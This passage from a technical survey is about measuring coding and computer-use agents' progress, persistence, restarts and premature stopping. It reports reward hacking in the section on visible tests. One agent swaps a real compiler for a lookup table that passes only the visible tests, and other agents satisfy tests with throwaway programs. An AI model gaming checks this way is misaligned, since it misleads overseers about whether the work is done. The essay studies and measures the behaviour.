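The difference was even larger on 24 small code-repair tasks. The standard and stop-blocking harnesses completed none, and tracking raised the completion rate to 38% in one base harness and 42% in the other. Aider, an open-source coding harness, completed 22 of the 24 with or without tracking. Comparisons of two models' persistence should at least use the same harness for both, and preferably several, since one harness may suit one model better.

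A harness that blocks the model's attempts to stop supplies part of the persistence, as does one that restarts the model after every failure. A reader should therefore count each blocked attempt as a stop by the model.

Cai and colleagues also tested two finished products, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, on the largest collection tasks. Each solved 7 of 9 tasks with a target of 50 and 3 of 9 with a target of 100. Adding an instruction to keep a checklist of accepted, rejected and remaining items did not change any of the four results.

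We should expect some decline even if persistence doesn't weaken, because a longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. If an agent has a 7 in 9 chance of getting through each block of 50 items, it should finish about 60% of the tasks with 100 items, or five or six out of nine. The observed result of three is lower, but chance alone would produce three or fewer about one time in eleven. The four results also come from the same small set of tasks, so they aren't independent confirmations. The experiment shows that high counts remained difficult for these products, but not that the agents became less persistent as the count rose.

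### Milestones and partial credit

Most goals aren't a count of similar items, so researchers divide them into milestones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, did this for household tasks, text games, websites and office tools. For a task with K subgoals g₁ to g_K, they defined the progress rate at step t as

rₜ = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

Here sᵢ is the state of the environment at step i, and f is 1 if that state matches the subgoal and 0 otherwise. For example, the task of putting a clean egg in the microwave has four subgoals: open the fridge, take the egg, wash it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25.

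The score depends on how the researchers divide the task. Opening the fridge counts as much as washing the egg, and the same agent would score 0 if the designer had left out the fridge. Ma and colleagues labelled the subgoals by hand and rewrote about 5% of the problems so that each had only one sequence of subgoals. A single sequence is reasonable for the egg task, but a programming task can often be solved in several ways that share few intermediate states.

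*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reduces the labelling work by having a language model judge the subgoals. The paper still defines progress as the share of subgoals achieved, but the subgoals are notes in ordinary language that can cover the agent's tool calls and replies as well as the state of the environment. The judge can make mistakes that a fixed check would not, so its verdicts are weaker evidence that the work is done.

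For long technical tasks, the most detailed results come from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. The benchmark has 46 tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a data pipeline, that agents carry out through a command line. At the end of a run, fixed checks give each subtask k a score rₖ between 0 and 1, and the total reward is

R = Σₖ wₖrₖ / Σₖ wₖ

The weights wₖ are equal by default, but the designers gave the final goal more weight where they thought it necessary. A run passes if R is at least 0.95. Of 782 runs by 17 models, 50 passed and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 made some measurable progress that a pass rate alone would not show. Grok 4.5 did best, passing 28.3% of the tasks.

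Most of the unresolved runs, 518 of 660 (79%), hit the 90-minute time limit. (The 660 doesn't match the other totals, since 782 runs with 50 passes should leave 732 unresolved.) Each model's timed-out runs had a mean reward between 0.10 and 0.35, which suggests that a few extra minutes wouldn't have been enough for most of them to finish. A much longer limit would probably have produced fewer timeouts. The 79% is partly a product of the design, because Li and colleagues adjusted the difficulty until the tasks were challenging for one model with a 90-minute limit.

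These results also can't show how many of the timed-out agents were persisting productively, because the grader runs only once, on the files and programs the agent leaves behind. If two runs end at 0.30, one may have gained its last points a minute before the limit, while the other may have reached 0.30 in the first twenty minutes and then looped for over an hour. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to save copies of the environment during the run and grade each copy.

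In another 124 unresolved runs, the agent stopped by itself. Kimi K2.6 stopped at an average reward of 0.11, while the newer Kimi K2.7 Code stopped at 0.51. Li and colleagues call 14 of the 124 runs false finishes because their reward was at least 0.75, but they based this label only on the score, as *iOSWorld* did with its labels. Seven of the 14 came from a single task, each from a different model that stopped at a reward between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. That task's hidden checks may have been hard to anticipate.

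A reward of 0.80 does not necessarily mean that four-fifths of the work is done, because the remaining subtask could take longer than all the others together. Partial credit is most useful for comparing runs on one task, where the weights are the same.

### Progress on visible tests only

An agent can raise its verified progress without doing the work if it can see the checks. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far this goes on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent could run a visible set of tests that covered each feature separately. A hidden set combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding any requirement to the specification. The gap is

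Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

In the most extreme case, OpenAI's Codex was building a C compiler. It wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search for a solution, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. By that measure the search had made great progress, but it had replaced a half-working compiler with one that didn't work at all.

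Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed 100% of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping records couldn't use columns produced by joining two tables. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking (raising a score without achieving what the score should measure). An agent that honestly tried to combine the features and failed would produce the same gap, so Δ is better understood as the amount by which visible progress overstates real progress.

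The overstatement tended to be worse on larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Showing the agent additional tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

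Hiding all the tests doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to write a software library. When they could see the tests, the agents passed them with a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. They built too little of the library when the tests were hidden.

It seems best to give the agent some checks to use while it works and to measure its progress with different ones. Li and colleagues do roughly this, with public checks that cover file formats and a few simple examples. Most of the reward comes from hidden cases with renamed fields, missing values or rotated images. PushBench has less protection against gaming, because the agent learns during the run which submissions the grader accepts.

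### Progress that is later destroyed

An agent can also write a correct fix and then undo it. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, studied 914 failed SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had edited at least half of the functions that needed changing. In 97 of them, an edit partway through closely resembled the correct patch, but a later edit overwrote or spoiled it. In five of the 97, the earlier edit matched the reference patch except for details such as spacing, and all five passed when the researchers resubmitted them to the grader.

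One of the five was a Django bug that Qwen3-32B had to fix. A text field with no maximum length was still receiving a length check. At turn 34 the agent added the missing condition, which was all the bug required. Fourteen steps later it made the same repair again, but replaced a larger block of text and deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. Its final submission contained only a script for reproducing the error.

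The other 92 runs are weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues classed 25 of the earlier edits as near matches, 66 as partial matches and one as different, and they have not established that any of these would have passed. The pattern doesn't seem to be caused by long runs. It appeared in about 10% to 11% of failures whether the runs were short or long, and the damage came a median of only six steps after the good edit.

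Kim and colleagues propose saving any edit that passes the tests so that later edits can't destroy it. The five successes show that such edits exist, but not that an agent could recognise them. A simple version of the proposal runs the benchmark's own tests for the bug after each relevant edit, but an agent in ordinary use wouldn't have those tests. The project's existing tests are a poor substitute because they usually missed the bug in the first place, so relying on them could save a wrong patch. Testing after every relevant edit could also require 10 to 40 times as many test runs.

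Common progress measures handle this kind of loss badly. AgentBoard's progress rate is a running maximum, so an agent that washes the egg and then drops it on the floor keeps its credit. PushBench's count can't fall either, since an item stays accepted. Li and colleagues' reward has the opposite problem, because it records only the final state and would give no sign that the agent had ever done better. A scorer needs both the current value and the best so far. If pₜ is the share of the goal that the grader would confirm at step t, the loss at that step is

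lossₜ = (max over i ≤ t of pᵢ) − pₜ

In the Django run, p rises from 0 to 1 at turn 34 and returns to 0 when the second edit breaks the field, so the run ends with a loss of 1. The agent needed to protect its work. An agent that never found the fix would also end at p = 0, but its loss would be 0 and it would need a better idea.

A drop in verified progress is not always a mistake, because an agent may have to dismantle a partial solution to build a complete one. A drop that the agent never recovers from is stronger evidence of a problem than a temporary one.

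### Work that moves no milestone

Verified progress also misses useful diagnosis. For the one-line floatformat bug, the grader would show no progress until the agent made the correct edit, and full progress after it. Before that edit, an agent narrowing down the cause would score the same as one opening files at random, so the measure can't distinguish them when the difference matters most.

Researchers can try to add milestones for investigation. Kim and colleagues take the files and functions changed by the reference patch and calculate what share of the files the agent opened, what share of the functions it read, and what share of the functions it edited. An agent that finds the right function then gets some credit before it has fixed anything. The choice of functions is not very arbitrary, since on 350 tasks that at least two models solved, the successful patches changed exactly the same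 functions 93.7% of the time. Harder tasks may allow more variety, however, and a valid fix in an unexpected place would score badly.

These milestones show where the agent looked but not what it learned. For the five stronger models in the study, 61% to 69% of failures in SWE-agent and OpenHands came from runs that edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. The milestones also give no credit for reading code that the correct patch doesn't change, even if that code reveals the cause. When Kim and colleagues extended the list of relevant files to include direct callers and callees of the changed functions, the average share of listed files that agents opened fell from 76% to 29%. The original list omits some files worth reading, while the extended list includes many that an agent can safely ignore. Neither list gives credit for an experiment that rules out a wrong explanation,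 even though it may improve the agent's chance of success.

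## Progress measured as the chance of success from a given step

The prefix value can give credit for diagnosis that completes none of the task, because it measures how likely the agent is to succeed. A prefix is the part of a run up to some step, and its value is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there with the budget it has left. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, write it as

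V(hₜ) = Pr(Y = 1 | hₜ, π, B − t)

Here hₜ is the history after t steps (the task plus every action and result so far), π is the agent, including its harness, and B is the budget in steps. Y is 1 if the grader accepts the final work and 0 otherwise. The prefix value equals p(x), the agent's pass rate on task x, before the first step, and it is 0 at the end of a failed run.

Nobody can read this probability off a transcript, because it depends on what the agent would have done next. Shen and colleagues estimate it by resuming the run many times:

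1. They start a fresh copy of the environment and rerun the recorded commands up to step t, checking after each one that the output and the files match the record.
2. They give the agent its own messages up to that step and let it continue with the remaining B − t steps. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the continuations differ.
3. They grade each continuation and take the share that succeed as the estimate.

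If 3 of 8 continuations from a step succeed, the estimated chance of success is 0.375. The standard error is √(V(1 − V)/K), where V is the chance of success and K is the number of continuations. When V is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18 with 8 continuations and 0.09 with 32, so small differences between neighbouring steps are weak evidence of a real change in the chance of success.

### Drops, turning points and restarts

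The drop at step t is Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and a negative drop is a gain. When we add up the drops in a run of n steps, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

Σ Δₜ = [V(h₀) − V(h₁)] + [V(h₁) − V(h₂)] + … + [V(hₙ₋₁) − V(hₙ)] = V(h₀) − V(hₙ)

On a failed run, V(hₙ) is 0, so the drops sum to the pass rate p(x). Dividing each drop by p(x) gives that step's share of the loss.

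Shen and colleagues use these values to define three points in a failed run:

- The decisive step is the one with the largest drop.
- The point of no return is the earliest step from which the value stays at or below 0.15, with 95% confidence at each step. No successes in 24 continuations is enough to certify a step, but one success is not.
- The restart point is the earliest step at which R(x, B − t) − V(hₜ) ≥ 0.10. R(x, b) is the chance that a fresh run succeeds within b steps, so the rule compares continuing with starting again on the steps that remain.

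Suppose an agent has 40 steps to get a web server running, and it succeeds in half of its runs. The table tracks one failed run.

| After step | What the agent has just done | Chance if it continues | Chance of a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | Reran the start command with cosmetic changes | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 14 | Read the log and found the encryption key in the wrong folder | 0.70 | 0.33 |
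| 20 | Overwrote the key while moving it | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 40 | Ran out of steps | 0 | 0 |

The drops over the four stretches are 0.15, −0.35, 0.65 and 0.05, which sum to 0.50, the pass rate. The server is down throughout, so a count of grader-confirmed work would be zero in every row. The prefix value separates the loop, which lowered the chance of success by 0.15, from the diagnosis, which raised it by 0.35.

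Restarting after the loop would hardly have helped, because a fresh run had almost the same chance of success as continuing. By step 20, a fresh run's chance is 0.20 higher because a restart would bring back the original key, so the agent has passed its restart point.

### Measured curves and judges' labels

Shen and colleagues applied the method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their main agent used the open model Qwen3.6-27B in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness, with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted each task eight times, and 68% of the runs succeeded. They took failed runs only from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved two to six times, because the method can't detect a drop in the chance of success if a run had no chance to begin with.

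This gave them 47 failed runs that they could replay exactly. They used about 331 continuations per run to trace how the chance of success changed from step to step. They repeated the study with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 34% of its runs and provided 60 failed runs.

Four OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) then read the main agent's transcripts and looked for the earliest mistake in each. They marked a step 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times. In 107 of the 162 cases (66%), the agent's chance of success did not fall at the marked step. Only 7 of the marks were on the decisive step or in the short interval containing it, and 43 were after the point of no return. For the smaller agent, the chance of success did not fall at the marked step in 63% of cases.

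One run on a Matplotlib bug in subfigure spacing shows how this can happen. Nine of 32 continuations from the end of step 5 succeeded. At step 6 the agent decided the fault must lie in a different class and ran a harmless file search. None of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent first wrote out its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth, o3, marked step 49, a passing test run.

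In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit. The failed edits and retries later in a transcript may therefore result from an earlier wrong diagnosis. A loop is not necessarily the cause of a failure, even when it is the most visible problem in the run.

The finding that labels missed the decisive step is weaker than it looks, because the decisive step is hard to locate. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

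Measuring the chance of success directly at each label gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on locating the decisive step. With at least 16 continuations on each side of the label, this method would miss a real drop from 0.35 to 0.25 about a third of the time. It would usually detect larger drops, and only 9 of the 162 labels had a measured drop of 0.2 or more.

The labels were still better than chance. For each of the two GPT-6 judges, the labelled step and the steps immediately before and after it accounted for 16% of the lost value on average, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step. A human programmer who labelled 30 of the failed runs had similar trouble. The value did not fall at 5 of the 10 labels that the researchers could measure.

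The point of no return should be easier to establish than a single decisive step, but the definition requires checking every later step, and the procedure doesn't do this. In one run on a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, it certified step 76 as the point of no return, yet all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded, so at least one of the 47 certified points is wrong.

### Lost value and lost budget

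A prefix value can fall simply because the agent has fewer steps left. To separate this from damage to the agent's prospects, write V(h, b) for the chance of success from history h with b steps remaining. The loss between steps s and t then splits into two parts:

V(hₛ, B − s) − V(hₜ, B − t) = [V(hₛ, B − s) − V(hₜ, B − s)] + [V(hₜ, B − s) − V(hₜ, B − t)]

The first bracket compares the two positions with the same number of steps left, so it measures how much the agent's position worsened. The second measures the effect of having fewer steps left. Suppose that, in the web server example, giving the agent back its ten steps after the loop would raise its chance of success from 0.35 to 0.48. The loop then lowered that chance by 0.02 by worsening the agent's position and by 0.13 by using up steps.

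Most loops should have this pattern, because an empty retry usually leaves the work as it was. Some will also lower the agent's chance of success, because a record full of failed calls can make another repeat more likely, given the copying that Gumaan found in very small models.

Shen and colleagues made a coarser version of this comparison on ten runs, estimating the chance of success at each point with the full 100 steps instead of the steps that remained. The largest drop stayed within three steps of its original position in six runs. It moved later in the other four, reaching the final step in two. With a full budget, the agents in those two runs still had a substantial chance of success just before the end, so they had mainly run short of steps.

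The step budget also affected the main results, because 31% of all continuations ran out of steps. Most of these came from 18 runs that had originally hit the limit. Without those runs, 61% of labels still show no drop, so the shrinking budget doesn't explain the finding about judges.

The smaller agent's curves are poor evidence about where it went wrong. It exhausted the budget in 58% of its continuations, and the full-budget check moved the largest drop later in all ten runs tested.

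Two other controls support the estimates, but only weakly. On five runs, continuations from step 0 succeeded at rates compatible with the task's ordinary pass rate, though eight continuations would reveal only a large mismatch. The researchers also repeated their estimates at 30 points and found a median difference of zero and a maximum of 0.38. At half of those points, neither set of eight continuations had any successes, so agreement there is weak evidence that the estimates are reliable.

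### When a restart pays

Shen and colleagues calculated what would happen if a controller restarted runs at different points. The first column of results covers only failed runs, and the second covers all runs of the same tasks, including those that would have succeeded without a restart.

| Where the controller restarts | Success on failed runs | Success on all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0.44 |
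| Measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Decisive step | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5's label | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Step 10 of every run | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Restarting at the measured point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at any judge's label lowered it. On failed runs alone, restarting at the two GPT-6 judges' labels worked slightly better than restarting at the measured point. It did worse overall because these judges also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, and restarting a successful run could make it fail.

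Shen and colleagues had traced values only for failed runs, so for the measured policies they assumed that the controller would never restart a run that was going to succeed. A real controller would sometimes make that mistake, so the comparison favors the measured policies. The results are good evidence that the GPT-6 judges could not tell failing runs from successful ones, but not that the judges chose worse moments to restart the failing runs.

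The restart rule also picked up noise. Of the 30 runs with a restart point, 13 had it at step 0, before the agent had done anything. Continuing and restarting are the same at step 0, so any apparent advantage of restarting there comes from sampling error.

In a better test, the agent actually started afresh eight times for each of the 30 runs, with only the steps that the original run had left. It succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. For the 13 runs restarted at step 0, restarting made no difference, as expected (26% against 27%). For the other 17, fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time, against 25% for continuing. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the rule tends to pick points where the estimate for continuing happened to be low.

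The clearest case was a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The value had fallen to zero by step 19, but seven of the eight fresh runs succeeded. None of the four judges had found a mistake in the failed run.

A controller couldn't make these measurements during ordinary work, because they require many continuations and a grader. Anyone who had both could just submit a continuation that passed. A practical controller has to predict the value from the transcript instead. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small monitor to do this, with 0.6 billion parameters. The monitor reads the bug report, the last eight steps and the latest step that produced a patch.

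They tested the monitor on SWE-bench Verified with the same model and harness family as Shen's main agent. When allowed to interrupt about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor caught 68% of the failing runs. Each restarted run received a fresh budget.

| After an alarm | Tasks solved | Caught failures recovered | Interrupted successes lost | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 66.6% | – | – | – |
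| Restart from nothing | 66.8% | 20.2% | 27.5% | 18.2% |
| Restart with earlier edits available | 71.8% | 28.9% | 8.8% | 43.8% |

Restarting from nothing gained about 4.6 percentage points by recovering failed runs but lost about 4.4 by interrupting runs that would have succeeded, a net gain of only about 0.2 points. Clearing the conversation but letting the agent inspect, apply or ignore its earlier edits worked better.

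This result suggests that earlier work can still be useful when the prefix value is low. The value reflects the files and the conversation together, and the conversation may be what keeps the agent on the wrong path. Shen's restart rule compares only continuing with starting from nothing. Estimating the value with the files kept and the conversation cleared would help show whether the files or the conversation is responsible for the low value.

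### Agents that always make the same mistake

The prefix value depends on the agent, which makes loops hard to detect. Suppose that, after a certain error, an agent repeats the failed edit until its budget runs out in 95% of runs. Its chance of success is already 0.05 when the error appears, and it stays near 0.05 for much of the loop. The prefix value therefore barely drops, even though the agent is plainly looping.

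If the same error occurs in every run of a task, the pass rate is 0.05 and the study would probably have excluded the task. Shen and colleagues excluded 36 of the 150 tasks for the main agent and 78 for the smaller one because the agent solved them at most once in eight tries. Their curves therefore omit the tasks where an agent's worst recurring errors may matter most.

This also limits what the 66% figure can show about judges. If the value doesn't fall at a marked step, the step was no worse than what this agent usually does from that position. It may still be a real mistake, because the agent would have made the same mistake in most continuations anyway.

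One remedy is to replace the agent's action with a different one. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a proposed repair by the difference between the success rates of continuations with and without it. If replacing the tenth identical edit with a look at the file raises the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.60, the difference of 0.55 measures how much repeating the edit hurt the agent's chances. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead draws a new action from the same agent and measures how the outcomes shift. It has the same difficulty with habits, because the new action will usually be the same as the old one.

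Comparing different models requires a reference agent to continue from the positions each model reaches. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of this idea to mathematical reasoning. It scores each step of one model's solution by how much the step changes the success rate of another policy, called the prover.

The prover has to be neither too strong nor too weak. A very weak one fails from every position, and a very strong one succeeds from every position, so neither registers a difference between a good step and a bad one. Setlur and colleagues varied the strength by letting a model make K attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, and the selection is perfect, the chance that at least one succeeds is

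1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

Suppose a good step leaves q at 0.3 and a bad step leaves it at 0.1. With one attempt, the difference is 0.20. With four attempts, the chances of at least one success are 0.76 and 0.34, a difference of 0.42. With 32 attempts, both chances are close to 1 and the difference is only 0.03. In the paper's search experiments with a small model, four attempts worked better than two or 32. The paper also reports that a 9-billion-parameter prover was more useful to a 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model was as its own prover.

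Extra attempts by the same model won't reveal a habitual loop, because an agent that always loops has q = 0 whatever K is. The reference has to be an agent that doesn't share the habit. Setlur and colleagues chose provers to improve search and training, not to compare models fairly, so their results don't identify the right reference for transcripts. Using several references would at least show whether a ranking depends on the choice of reference.

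A reference agent's chance of success can be higher than the original agent's, because the reference may use information that the original would have ignored. If the original agent prints a log containing the answer but carries on with its wrong theory, only the reference's chance rises. Measuring both could be useful, because a rise in only the reference's chance would suggest that the original agent found something helpful and failed to use it.

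### Sensible attempts that fail

A drop can also come from bad luck. Suppose an agent with a 0.60 chance of success downloads a package from a server that fails one time in ten. A successful download would raise its chance to 0.68, while a failure would corrupt the installation and lower it to 0.08. The agent's average chance after the download is 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.62, so downloading is a slightly better choice than what the agent usually does. If the download fails, the prefix value still drops by 0.52.

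Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show how to divide such a change. They treat chance as a second player that moves after the agent. For a task with a single outcome at the end, their result gives

V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁) = Aₜ + Lₜ

Aₜ, the skill term, is the average value after the chosen action minus the value before it. Lₜ, the luck term, is the value the agent reached minus that average. For the failed download, Aₜ is +0.02 and Lₜ is −0.54. Over a whole run, the outcome equals the pass rate plus all the skill and luck terms. To estimate skill and luck separately, a researcher would have to repeat the same action many times and estimate the value of each result, which multiplies the computation needed.

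Randomness in the environment probably played little part in the SWE-bench study, because the agents had no network access and the researchers discarded runs whose outputs they couldn't reproduce. But a sensible attempt can fail even when nothing is random. Suppose the evidence makes one explanation of a bug three times as likely as another, but the less likely one is true on this task. The agent is right to test the likelier explanation first, yet its chance of success may fall because the test leaves fewer steps for finding the real cause.

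Pan and Schölkopf's method would attribute this loss to skill, since repeating the test always gives the same result. Judging the choice fairly would require averaging over many tasks in which the agent sees similar evidence. A drop therefore shows where success became less likely, but a reader still has to check whether the agent had good reason for what it did.

### Cost and replay

The 47 curves required 15,576 continuations, many of them dozens of steps long. About a sixth of these were used to test the judges' labels, so a curve without that testing would need around 276. Shen and colleagues calculated that skipping the final round of extra sampling would reduce this to 147, but the procedure would then find the exact decisive step only 16% of the time.

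Requiring exact replay also excluded 24 of the 94 transcripts the researchers tried to replay, mostly because the commands had printed values, such as random tokens, that changed between executions. These were coding tasks in isolated containers, which are among the easiest agent environments to rebuild. Researchers can't reset an email, a purchase or a conversation with a customer to an earlier step, so measuring prefix values for such work would require a simulated environment.

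Where replay is possible, a researcher can check one suspicious stretch without estimating the whole curve, by running 32 continuations from the start of the possible loop and 32 from its end. The success rate would have to change by about 0.25 between the two points to stand out from sampling error. To find out whether the stretch did any harm beyond using up steps, the researcher would also need to restore those steps to the budget for the continuations from the end.

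## Stopping too early and stopping rightly

An agent may be right to stop before finishing if the task is impossible or the only way forward needs a permission it lacks. To call a stop premature, a reader has to know what would probably have happened if the agent had continued. METR labelled half of o1's failures as abandonment without assessing this, so its count doesn't show how many of those runs could still have succeeded.

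### What continuing was worth

The prefix value V, the chance of success from a given step, supplies half of the comparison. The other half is cost. Let W be the value of a finished task, c the cost of a step, and m the average number of further steps the agent would use. Continuing is worthwhile if

V × W > c × m

so the chance of success has to exceed cm / W.

A coding agent might have a limit of 60 steps, at $0.20 each, for repairs worth $60 apiece. Suppose it stops after step 12 in two runs. In the first, a test is still failing and the agent has thought of a likely cause but hasn't checked it. In the second, it stops because the project lacks a data file that the repair needs.

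| | Unchecked cause | Missing file |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the agent continues | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Average further steps | 30 | 45 |
| Cost of those steps | $6.00 | $9.00 |
| Chance of success × $60 | $18.00 | $1.20 |
| Expected gain from continuing | $12.00 | −$7.80 |
| Chance needed to break even | 10% | 15% |

The first stop is premature quitting, because it gives up an expected $12. The second is justified, provided the agent says the file is missing.

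This calculation compares stopping with carrying on in the agent's usual way, which may not be the best alternative. In the second run, searching the project's version history might take two steps ($0.40) and have a 5% chance of turning up a deleted copy of the file. Suppose that with the copy, the agent would succeed 80% of the time after ten more steps ($2). Searching once, and stopping if nothing turns up, has an expected value of 0.05 × (0.8 × $60 − $2) − $0.40 = $1.90. So the agent stopped two steps too early, even though continuing to the limit would have been a waste.

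V here is the agent's own chance of success. If an agent would only have looped for another 45 steps, it was right to stop, even if a stronger reference agent could have finished the job from there. The agent failed because it lacked skill, and persisting longer would not have changed that.

Stopping is justified, even at V = 0.9, if the agent could finish only by breaking a rule, such as by switching off a security check. A grader that looks only at the final work would count finishing that way as a success, so anyone estimating V has to score continuations that break the rules as failures.

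Most benchmarks don't penalize steps below the limit. When the step penalty c is 0, every stop with any chance of success left is premature, which seems too harsh on an agent that wasn't told that steps carried no penalty. It's fairer to use the penalties the agent was given and, if it was given none, to report the result for a second set of penalties as well.

### Resuming a stopped run

A researcher can estimate V for a stopped run by adapting the replay method that Shen and colleagues used. An agent resumed just before its stop will often stop again, so the researcher has to override that decision, either by removing the agent's option to finish or by answering its final message with a neutral instruction to continue. The success rate of the continuations and the number of steps they use then show whether continuing was worthwhile.

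Telling an agent "please continue" can reveal that something is wrong, so an agent that thought it had finished may recheck work it would otherwise have left alone. Sending the same message after successful runs would show how much the message itself changes behaviour, including how often it leads an agent to spoil finished work.

Showing that a stop was justified takes many runs. If all 16 continuations fail, the chance of success could still be as high as 17% (the 95% upper limit), which is above the break-even chance in both examples. Ruling out a 10% chance takes 29 failures in a row. Resuming 100 different stopped runs once each requires fewer runs per stop. If 20 succeed, the average chance of success was about 20%, give or take 8 points, but the result doesn't show which stops were premature.

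A harness that blocks stopping can run a rough version of this test on a whole benchmark. When Cai and colleagues did this, GPT-5.4 completed more collection tasks but still no work-unit tasks, so its stops seem to have prevented completions only on the collection tasks.

### Partial scores and end conditions

Published failure counts mostly use easier substitutes. *iOSWorld*, for example, uses the partial score to separate "premature stop" from "gave up". Its five leading models had 422 failures when given a list of screen elements as well as the screenshot. In 51% of these, the model used all 50 steps. Another 26% were classed as "gave up" and 23% as "premature stop".

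The score measures how much the agent had done, not how likely it was to finish the rest. The GPT-5.4 run that ended one button press short of ordering a taxi had 42 steps left, so continuing would almost certainly have been worthwhile if the user wanted the ride. The Opus run that "gave up" on a game-day plan at step 44 had only six steps left. It might still have succeeded, because many of Opus's runs on tasks of this type finished late, with its success rate rising from 17% at step 30 to 54% at step 50.

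A single disputed criterion could also change the label of a run near the cutoff, such as the game-day run, which scored 0.65, just under the cutoff of 0.67. A task has 8.4 scoring criteria on average, so meeting one more typically adds about 0.12, and the scoring model disagreed with human annotators on about 13% of criteria.

Comparisons between types of task need similar care. Premature stops made up 48% of failures on single-app tasks and 18% on tasks that required the agent to work out the user's habits. The pass rates imply only 29 failures on the single-app tasks, so the 48% is about 14 runs. Short tasks also rarely exhaust the budget, so the other two labels, including premature stopping, make up a larger share of failures.

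Another substitute is to check the last output against the instructions. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) extract from the instructions what the final output must contain. Their system reports premature termination if a language model judges that the last output falls short. This check is easy to apply to any transcript, but it doesn't show why the run ended or what more work would have achieved.

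In one of their own examples, a web agent kept clicking the same page without result, and then a content filter rejected one of the system's requests and the whole run crashed. The rule would apply because the output was incomplete, even though the agent never decided to stop. The rule would also flag an agent that correctly reported a missing file, unless the instructions listed such a report as an acceptable ending. It can also miss an agent that gives up and guesses. Some instructions ask for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, and such an agent can supply all three.

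Bi and colleagues' test set partly supplies the missing comparison, because they inserted failures, including premature termination, into runs that had originally succeeded. For each inserted stop, at least one continuation is known to have worked, though one success doesn't show how likely success was. Across all ten types of failure in the set, their system named the right type in 42% to 46% of cases, compared with about 20% for a model that read the whole transcript at once.

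On open-ended work, it is hard to decide what would have counted as success. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 research tasks, drawn mostly from recent papers, that each ran from a hypothesis to a written report. The 800 runs averaged 92.3 steps. If an agent on one of these tasks stopped after four turns with a hypothesis and no experiment, an end-condition rule would rightly flag the run, since agents on these tasks usually have dozens of steps of useful work left at that point.

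Estimating V for such a run would be much harder. On 70 of the 100 tasks, the environment doesn't measure the agent's progress toward a good result, so there is no automatic grader for the continuations. Fei and colleagues had an AI judge examine the code, data and logs as well as the report, and it agreed with human experts on which failure patterns were present at a kappa of 0.75. A judge of that quality could probably tell a finished study from a bare hypothesis, but it is less clear whether it could detect a small improvement in a nearly finished study.

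### Waiting for an answer

If the last message of that four-turn run had been "Shall I go ahead with this hypothesis?", the agent might have been waiting for a reply rather than quitting. Many harnesses can't record this difference. In *iOSWorld*, a run ends when the agent replies in text instead of using the phone, so a question to the user ends the run unanswered.

This could apply to the taxi run as well. Pressing the last button would have spent the user's money, and *iOSWorld*'s ethics statement encourages developers to have agents confirm irreversible operations. GPT-5.4 had a good reason to pause if its final message asked for confirmation, but it left the job undone if the message only reported the fare.

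A stop counts as waiting if the agent asks for something that only the user can supply and that affects what it should do next. The researcher can check this by supplying the answer and letting the run continue. If the answer was in a file the agent could have opened, the agent handed back work it should have done, and the stop is closer to quitting. If the agent knows that nobody will reply, it should usually make a reasonable assumption, state it and carry on, unless the next step is dangerous or can't be undone.

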